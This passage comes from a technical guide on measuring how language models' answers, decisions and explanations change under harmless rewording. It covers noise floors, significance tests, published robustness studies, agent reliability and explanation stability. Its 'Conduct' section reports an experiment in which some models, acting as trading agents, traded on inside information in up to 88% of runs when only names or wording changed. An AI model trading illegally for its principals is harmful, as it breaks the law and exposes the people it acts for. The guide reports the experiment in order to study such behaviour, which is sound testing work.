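or 60% of questions. With twenty wordings, the figure is 36%. Any-variant accuracy would be almost 100% in both cases. Real errors are rarely independent. If the model always misses the same 5% of questions, its all-variants accuracy stays at 95%, and if no question is missed in more than one of ten wordings, it falls to 50%. Comparing two models on this measure is fair only if both face the same number of wordings.

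Random variation lowers all-variants accuracy too. If a tester ran one wording of each question ten times and required all ten answers to be right, a model that is right in 95% of runs on every question would score only about 60%. The noise floor for this measure is therefore the drop produced by rerunning one wording as many times as there are variants.

### Comparing 18 approvals with 12

Suppose the assistant approves an application in 18 of 20 runs, and approves the version with its two halves swapped in 12 of 20. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can use Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that the order makes no difference, so that the 30 approvals could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The probability that exactly $x$ of them fall in the first group of 20 is

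$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{30-x}}{\binom{40}{30}}$$

Adding the probabilities for 18, 19 and 20 gives 3.2%. A gap at least as large in the other direction is equally likely, so the total is about 6.5%. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the order has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, and 0.065 is slightly above that threshold.

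This doesn't show that the order is harmless, because 20 runs per version are too few to tell. If the tester runs each version 100 times and gets the same rates, 90 approvals against 60, the p-value falls to about 0.000001. The true gap is then probably between 19 and 41 percentage points.

A tester can estimate beforehand how many runs are needed. If the true rates are 90% and 60%, about 40 runs per version give a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. If they are 90% and 85%, the same chance requires roughly 700 runs per version. With enough runs, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so the tester should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter to applicants.

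### Grouped runs and many tests

Fisher's test treats every run as independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs of one application. It is not reasonable for 1,000 runs made up of 50 applications run 20 times each, because an assistant that approves an application once will probably approve it again. If $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same application, 50 groups of 20 contain about as much information as

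$$\frac{50\times 20}{1+(20-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With $\rho=0.5$ that is only 95. The simplest solution is to calculate one difference in approval rate for each application and analyse the 50 differences. Another is the bootstrap, in which software repeatedly draws 50 applications at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of those results indicates how uncertain the original one is.

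Repeated runs also let the tester separate the effect of wording from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in correct answers $Y$ into three parts, which for question $d$ and wording $p$ are

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_d\big(E[Y\mid d]\big)+E_d\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(E[Y\mid d,p])\big]+E_{d,p}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid d,p)\big]$$

The terms measure how much questions differ in difficulty, how much wording matters for a given question, and how much results vary between identical runs. *Brittlebench* ran each combination only once, so its figure for the effect of wording also includes variation between runs and is an upper bound. Variation between runs can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 4% of the variation in how much output the models produced, while repeated sampling from the same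 model explained 34%. For originality, prompts explained 36% and sampling explained 11%.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks each of the nine kinds of change to the benefits application at the 0.05 level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37% even when none of the changes affects the assistant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056 here. Holm's method is less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 0.05 by eight for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

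Correcting for multiple comparisons protects only against chance findings, not against confounding. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether features of a grading prompt affect how well different models agree when they use it. Of seven features compared, only the strictness of the required output format had a significant effect after Holm's correction. But strict prompts also differed in other ways, and when the researchers held those constant, the effect fell by more than half and was no longer significant.

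The tester may also need a stricter baseline than plain reruns. Suppose changing "Anna" to "Amira" lowers the approval rate by well more than the noise floor. The cause might be bias, or the assistant might react just as strongly to any small edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares a targeted change with harmless paraphrases that alter a similar share of the prompt's tokens. The name itself matters only if changing it has a larger effect than the paraphrases do.

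### Comparing free-text replies

Counting approvals works because there are only two decisions. A letter of advice can vary in endless harmless ways, so a tester needs a measure of whether its meaning has shifted. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, proposed one that works as follows:

1. Collect $k$ replies to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one.
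2. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score how similar pairs of replies are. One set of scores, $P_0$, compares the original replies with each other. The other, $P_1$, compares original replies with altered ones.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are. This distance, $T$, is the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle all $2k$ replies, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this $B$ times.

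If $c$ of the shuffles produce a distance of at least $T$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

Shuffling takes little extra computation because it reuses the same replies. The software has to shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores, because each reply contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by putting an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected replies to stay much the same for four medical roles and to change for four others, such as a comedian or a child. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no significant change for any medical role and a significant change in five of the eight comparisons for the other roles. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, instead showed significant changes for three medical roles and none of the others. Across nine models, 18 of the 72 comparisons were significant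 at the 0.05 level, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

Rauba and colleagues also compared changes that should alter advice on heart disease, such as a new cholesterol level, with changes that should not, such as a new name. They report on a conference poster that when they allowed false alarms on 5% of the irrelevant changes, the best of eight models gave detectably different answers for only 23% of the relevant ones. The models were old or small, and the low figure may be partly due to the test's limited sensitivity.

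The method can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores. Two letters to an applicant might differ only in the sentence that says "approved" or "refused", so their embeddings could be close. For the benefits assistant, the tester should extract the decision from each letter and compare approval rates directly, using this method only for the rest of the letter.

### Meaningless text before a question

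Random variation is especially easy to mistake for instability when a tester looks for the worst-affected questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with this in a large experiment on irrelevant text. They created ten 10,000-token passages of made-up words built from random letters. They placed these before questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice after each passage.

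Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability of a correct answer to question $i$ without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability after passage $j$. With $M$ passages, the average change for that question is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

Averaging $\Delta_i$ over all questions gives the change in accuracy, where gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues therefore define instability as the average size of the change, whatever its direction, over $N$ questions:

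$$\text{INS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

If one question becomes 30 points easier and another 30 points harder, accuracy stays the same but instability is 30 points. For the harmful changes alone, they define worst-tail degradation as the average loss among the $m$ questions that lost most:

$$\text{WTD}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Here $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next, and $m$ is a tenth of the questions.

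Both measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on that question in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average, and taking absolute values stops such gaps from cancelling. Worst-tail degradation also picks out the questions with the unluckiest runs. To estimate the noise floor, Zhang and colleagues drew at random from only the runs without added text to create both a fake "before" and a fake "after". They calculated the two measures for 1,000 of these fake experiments and subtracted the averages from the real results.

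These are the results for MMLU-Pro in percentage points, with some differences due to rounding:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability observed | Noise floor | Instability after subtraction | Worst-tail degradation after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
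| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Almost half of GPT-5.5's apparent instability was noise. Its accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 4 to 12 points more than chance would explain. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA. Meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points. A model can also appear stable because it has little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1 had low instability on Humanity's Last Exam partly because it got only 3.8% of the questions right to begin with.

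To check worst-tail degradation, the researchers chose the worst questions using half the runs and measured the loss on the other half, so that bad luck in the first half could not inflate the result. GPT-5.5's loss on MMLU-Pro was 12.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 18.4.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise alone would weaken such a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues also compared separate halves of each model's runs and found an average correlation of 0.73. Each model therefore has its own fairly stable set of fragile questions, so testers can't compile a list on one model and reuse it on another.

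Fragile questions were also hard to predict. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. A model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its answers varied without added text, predicted the size of the change only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21 when the researchers used separate runs for the two measurements. The correlation was 0.66 when the same runs supplied both figures, because chance variation in those runs affected both.

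All these results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Letting GPT-5.4 reason even briefly before answering greatly reduced both measures, though more reasoning did not always help and some badly affected questions remained. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the problem for models that always reason before they answer, but those models may still have it. Ten tokens were enough to cause some instability, and ordinary text, such as web pages and earlier questions from the same benchmark, caused it too.

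### When the grading causes the flip

Some apparent flips occur because the grading software fails to recognise an answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the format of the options. They graded the replies both by conventional fixed rules and by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each reply matched the correct answer.

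The contrast was greatest for Gemma-2, a small model from Google, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the fixed rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The fixed rule selected the answer option to which the model assigned the highest likelihood, without using the model's written reply. If the model was about to start its reply with "The correct option is", those likelihoods may have had little to do with its eventual answer.

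The grading method also affected which model looked best. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.30 under the fixed rule and 0.92 under the judge. Fixed rules can work well if they allow for different ways of writing an answer. On the MATH benchmark, where software checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal, the rankings were about as stable as they were under the judge.

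Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely a product of the evaluation, but their results support that only for average accuracy, not for individual questions. They also had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates led to right replies and others to wrong ones, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. Even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy barely moved, this happened on 14% of the questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gains and losses must have largely cancelled out. Hua and colleagues ran each template once at temperature zero, so rounding effects may account for some of the changes.

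A model judge can add its own inconsistency. When Hua and colleagues replaced the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini, most results hardly changed, but the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 0.020 to 0.005, so three quarters of that model's apparent sensitivity to wording depended on the choice of judge. *JudgeSense* had already found that most judges grade less consistently when their instructions are reworded.

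Even rare grading errors distort a measure that requires every answer to be right. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in 12 wordings, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the replies at random. Measured all-variants accuracy is then $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%, when the true figure is 100%. A tester can estimate the judge's random errors by having it grade the same saved replies several times. Repeated grading won't expose a mistake the judge makes every time, so a person should also check a sample, including some replies the judge accepted.

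## How often current models change their answers

Researchers have known for several years that trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) reported that accuracy on school mathematics problems varied widely when the numbers changed or the problem contained an irrelevant clause. In more recent tests, average accuracy has usually moved much less, but answers to individual questions still change, and how often depends heavily on the task.

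### Factual questions and mathematics

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues published results for 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). Each model answered the original questions and paraphrases that had passed the checks on meaning. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the originals, and the largest gap was 7.3 points.

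Individual results were less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the paraphrases differed from the result for the original wording. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Both maximums come from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest of the 13 models. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, changed less often:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority result | Questions whose result changed | Paraphrase sets with conflicting results |
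|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 5% | 8% |

On the two factual benchmarks, a result could be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so it could change without ever being correct. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only about 1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its result changed on 22% of all the questions. Nearly all of those changes must have been between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

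Models often missed a question in its original wording but got it right in at least one paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had knowledge they failed to retrieve. To improve retrieval, they asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six then gave more correct answers, but some also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% correct and 68.2% wrong, because it declined far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so it was probably guessing more. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that paraphrasing helps retrieval, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%.

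Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent. Reasoning at length before answering also improved consistency, but many answers still changed. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, were released in April 2025, more than a year before the results appeared.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

A paraphrase usually changes both vocabulary and grammar. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested the two separately on 23 models. They had a language model write one version of each item with synonyms and another with the sentences rearranged, for instance from active to passive. These were the average losses:

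| Benchmark | Task | Loss with synonyms | Loss with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.7 points of accuracy | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD | Finding the answer in a passage | 3.4 points of overlap with the right answer | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA | Open questions about clinical cases | 1.25 marks out of 50 | 0.54 marks |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But some of the loss on MMLU may come from rewording that damaged the questions. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong one from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Both original phrases are established names of theories, and the rewriting instructions said to keep technical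 terms.

The losses were also similar across models. Eighteen models scored between 62% and 86% on the original MMLU questions, and each lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. This could be because the changes spoiled some questions, or because all the models rely on the same familiar words.

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU and less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result seems to come mainly from the smallest models, which had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about the score expected from guessing among four options, and lost 0.9 points.

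Rewording also changed how the models ranked on SQuAD, though hardly at all on MMLU. On SQuAD, replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1 Nano from eighth to twelfth place, and rearranging sentences moved gpt-oss-120b from fourteenth to ninth. A buyer choosing between models with similar scores could therefore choose differently after a harmless rewording of the test. The newest models tested date from the summer of 2025. One of them, GPT-5 mini, lost 9.3 points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms.

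### Errors in medical text

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) imitated how people may write about their health when they are tired, ill or in a hurry. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, and deleted words. They tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT models on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of a message, classifying a medical abstract, and answering a question about a patient's notes.

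The study's main finding is that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. It fell by more than half in 15 cases, 12 of them involving GPT. However, the 270 cases come from only 72 experiments, each counted three or four times, once for each way of scoring it. When each experiment is counted once, performance was stable or improved in 40 and fell by more than half in 4, all of which involved deleted words. Deleting words can remove information needed to answer, so a worse answer doesn't necessarily show inconsistency.

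Some of the improvements are doubtful too. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was labelled "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the expected label. This raised the score, even though the original answer was reasonable and the alterations had obscured the evidence for it. Joshi and colleagues report average performance, so more individual answers may have changed than these figures suggest.

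### The argument that consistency follows competence

GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results less often on mathematics, where it was usually right, than on SimpleQA, where it was usually wrong. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this is a general pattern. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the temperature and added noise such as random strings. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 outputs agreed. Their argument runs as follows:

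1. Researchers have mostly measured consistency on difficult tasks, so their results don't show how models behave on tasks they have mastered.
2. Models are more consistent on tasks they perform better. Across the combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.
3. This is more than high accuracy would produce by chance. On film reviews, models were right 95% to 97% of the time and consistent on 81% to 94% of examples, when independent errors would have left them consistent on only 33% to 54%.
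4. The task matters more than the model, because models with similar performance usually have similar consistency.
5. Consistency will therefore improve as models master more tasks. Researchers can give it less separate attention, and very high performance on a task indicates that a model is ready for use on it.

The second premise has the best support. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar relationship in existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of ten table-reading datasets, with a correlation of 0.91 between average performance and consistency. But a strong relationship across very different datasets doesn't show that performance is a good guide to consistency when choosing a model for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within one point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and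 the smaller one on 56%. This also weakens the fourth premise.

The third premise proves less than it seems to because its comparison with chance treats every question as equally hard, so that a model with 96% accuracy has a 4% chance of error on each one. Real questions differ in difficulty. A model that always missed the same 4% of reviews would be perfectly consistent even if it had no special ability to cope with rewording. Consistency above the chance figure shows that errors cluster on particular examples, which is expected when some examples are harder than others.

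A model can do well on a task and still give many inconsistent answers. On the film reviews, between 6% and 19% of examples received at least one differing output across the 24 configurations, though some of that variation may be random because the configurations included changes of temperature. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting results on 15% of the paraphrase sets in GSM8K, despite answering 94% of the original questions correctly. A benefits office would need to know about such cases however well the model does on average, because they could lead it to refuse people who qualify.

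Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test closed models, agents that use tools, or changes that alter the meaning of the input. They excluded closed models because of the cost, but Faghih and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the pattern extends to at least one closed model. Competence may not help when a change alters the meaning. In Ismailov and Asanova's programming tests, models that could solve most of the original exercises often missed a one-word change to the task. Familiarity with an exercise can lead a model to overlook the change.

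### Agents that browse, search and act

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the newest. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 airline tasks whose answer keys had passed an earlier check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

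Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score, which combines repeatability, robustness and how well the agent predicts its own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve the same task.

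Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. Models still differed in how well they handled reworded instructions, although the latest ones were generally slightly better. On τ-bench, rewording reduced accuracy only a little for most of the leading models, but on GAIA it caused large drops for several. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slightly different reading of the request usually leads to the same action. On GAIA, a different reading may lead to a different web search, and every later step builds on the results.

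They also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder ones. Until agents are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can find the cause or keep it away from those tasks, but they can do neither if its failures are unpredictable.

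These findings are compatible with most of what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues observed. Their study compares tasks that models have mastered with tasks they have not, while Rabanser and colleagues followed progress on tasks that agents still often fail. Models could become more consistent on every task as they master it and still be inconsistent on the harder tasks that people then give them.

Small inconsistencies also matter more in long tasks. If each step independently goes the same way in 99% of runs, all 40 steps of a 40-step task go the same way in only about 67% of runs. An agent that is very good at reading a page or filling in a form can therefore still produce different outcomes when a task requires many such steps.

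The two studies also measure different things. One measures agreement across 24 configurations, which must approach 100% as accuracy does. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate reliability from accuracy, and their score for rewording is a ratio of accuracies. An agent that drops from 90% to 81% gets the same score as one that drops from 40% to 36%, so higher accuracy improves the score only if the proportional loss shrinks. This makes it less surprising that they found no clear relationship between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA tasks.

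A model's accuracy helps testers make a first guess about where it will be inconsistent. It can't replace a test on the actual task, particularly if the task takes many steps or the tester is choosing between models of similar ability.

### Conduct

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behavior as well as its factual answers. In one experiment, researchers told models they were trading agents at a company in financial trouble and gave them a tip about an unannounced merger, which would be illegal to trade on. The researchers wrote 36 variations of the scenario that changed names, punctuation, sentence structure or the whole text, and ran each one 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025.

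Three models committed no violations in some versions but did in 70% to 88% of runs in others. Changing only the company's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of illegal trading from 43% to 88% of runs. With 300 runs of each version, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points. Some of the full rewrites also changed other details. One put the announcement "tomorrow" and increased the stock's loss from 7% to 8%. Neither detail makes the trade legal, so the expected decision stays the same, but such versions test more than wording.

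Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b refused to make the trade in every version. This may mean that they are robust, or only that this scenario was far from the point where their decision would change. For the other models, the result shows that testing safety with a single prompt can mislead. A tester who picked a version with no violations in 300 runs could have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't trade on inside information.

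*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of moral choices, found that rewording had much less effect. It describes scenes in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object is about to be damaged, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. In one scene, a healthy Labrador stands in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader falls in beside it. The study records how often models put the person or animal first, without treating either choice as morally correct.

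To check the effect of wording, the researchers had another model paraphrase 285 scenes and kept the 262 paraphrases that two further models accepted. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times:

| Model | Person or animal first, original | Person or animal first, paraphrase | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
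| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable shift. The evidence of stability is weak for Jev, a model that returns structured decisions, because its interval includes a fall of 22 points. The paraphrases had to keep the two actions in their original order, so the study didn't test the effect of order. Li and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out effects from other rewordings.

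The models did respond to a change that should matter. In ten further scenes, only the person or animal was in serious danger. In one, for example, a cat fell from a high balcony while a cup fell towards padding. Each of the nine models in the main study put the person or animal first in at least 85% of replies to these scenes.

The insider-trading and moral-choice results differ partly because the researchers summarised them differently. The insider-trading experiment compared the highest and lowest rates among many versions of one scenario. In the moral-choice experiment, Li and colleagues averaged over 262 scenes with one paraphrase each, so opposite changes in different scenes could cancel out. A model could therefore show large swings in the first kind of test and no average change in the second.

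Many of the choices also varied without any rewording. DeepSeek V4 Pro, run four times on each original scene at its lowest reasoning setting, made both choices at least once on 35% of the scenes. MiniMax M3, which was not part of the paraphrase check, did so on 75%, but on 16% when the amount of reasoning was left up to the model. For such models, comparing one run of an original scene with one run of its paraphrase would have produced many apparent flips. Random variation also differs greatly between models on other tasks. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), ten repeated runs on simulated survey respondents agreed almost perfectly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but much less for GPT-5.4-mini.

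### Models released since mid-2026

There is little evidence on the newest models. *AlienBench* (November 2026) tests the creativity of models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model describes a creature from another planet and is scored on how novel the creature is. The researchers compared the original request with five rewordings, which used terms such as "imagine" or "picture" and "creature" or "organism". Each model wrote ten descriptions for each rewording.

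GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on four of the six wordings and lower on two. With only ten descriptions per rewording, some of this variation is probably due to chance. The task also has no correct answer, and the user may want a different creature each time.

None of these studies measured how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 changes a factual answer when someone rewords the question. More competent models tend to be more consistent, which suggests that newer models will change their answers less often on questions that older ones found hard. That link doesn't provide a rate for any particular model, so an office that wants to use a model for benefit decisions would have to measure the rate on the benefit applications it receives.

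## Whether the explanation stays the same

An assistant can keep its decision after a harmless change and still give a different reason for it, so a tester should compare decisions and reasons separately. Suppose the benefits assistant approves the applicant who earns 1,850 euros and has 14 months' residence, writing "Your income and residence both meet the rule." The tester then swaps the two halves of the application. Four outcomes are possible:

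| Decision | Reason | Example after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Approved. Your income and residence both meet the rule." | The swap had no visible effect, though a stock phrase would look the same |
| Same | Different | "Approved. You have lived here for more than 12 months." | The assistant left out a condition, or a different condition decided the case |
| Different | Same | "Refused. Your income and residence both meet the rule." | The stated reason did not determine the decision |
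| Different | Different | "Refused. You have not lived here long enough." | The assistant misread the altered input, or found a reason to fit a decision it reached in some other way |

Most research on explanation stability, the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, concerns the second row. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the third row, keeping the same reasoning while changing the action, among the failures of current models. This failure is easy to miss when the reason is as vague as "We assessed your income and residence", which fits either decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, a study of language models that screen job applicants, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that stated reasons could stop matching the rest of an assessment even when the decision stayed the same.

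Reasons also vary when the same input runs twice, so they need a noise floor of their own.

### Explanations computed by a separate method

When a system doesn't write its own reasons, testers can compute an importance score for each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel. Three kinds of method are common.

LIME makes many versions of the input with parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the weights in the sum are the importance scores.

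SHAP scores each part of the input by how much it adds to the model's output, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players. Suppose the assistant's probability of approval is 10% if the application states neither income nor residence, 30% with income alone, 20% with residence alone and 90% with both. Income adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its score is 45. Residence adds 10 or 60, so its score is 35. The two scores sum to 80, the full rise from 10% to 90%.

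LIME could score the same assistant differently. If it gave no weight to the version with neither fact, income would score 70 and residence 60. Two explanations can therefore disagree because the methods differ, so a tester has to use the same method and settings before and after a change.

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They calculate how fast the model's score $S$ for its chosen label would change if each input $x_j$ changed slightly. In the simplest version, the importance of input $j$ is

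$$I_j=\frac{|\partial S/\partial x_j|}{\sum_i|\partial S/\partial x_i|}$$

If the score rises by 3 per unit of one input and falls by 1 per unit of the only other input, their importances are 75% and 25%. This version ignores direction, so it can't show whether an input counted for or against the label.

### Change in the explanation per unit of input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of stability for scores like these. Let $E(x)$ be the list of importance scores for input $x$. The measure looks at all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and finds the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

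$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\leq\varepsilon}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

This estimates the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change near a point. A low value means the explanation is stable.

As an invented example, take a version of the assistant that receives income and residence as numbers. SHAP gives scores of 0.45 for income and 0.35 for residence to the applicant with 1,850 euros and 14 months. The tester tries three neighbours, measuring income in hundreds of euros and residence in months:

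| Neighbour | Distance from the original | Scores (income, residence) | Change in scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,860 euros, 14 months | 0.1 | 0.48, 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,950 euros, 14 months | 1 | 0.37, 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1,850 euros, 15 months | 1 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the explanation changes by $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.5. This is the largest ratio, so it is the estimate, even though the explanation changes least in that row. A wider search might find a neighbour with a larger ratio, so the true value could be higher.

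The ratios also depend on the units. If the tester measured income in single euros, the first ratio would drop to 0.005 and the third row would have the largest ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that no particular value is ideal, and they use the measure only to compare methods on the same data. They compare each case only with real cases close to it when tiny changes make no sense, as with categories.

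They found that small changes to an input could alter the explanation a lot even when the prediction barely changed. An image classifier labelled a photograph "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308 and a nearly identical copy with 0.7307, yet the importance maps for the two looked very different. LIME and similar methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random choice of altered inputs. The measure exaggerates this noise because it divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. If LIME's scores differ by 0.01 between runs, two inputs only 0.001 apart will give a ratio of about 10.

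### Importance maps that moved while the label stayed

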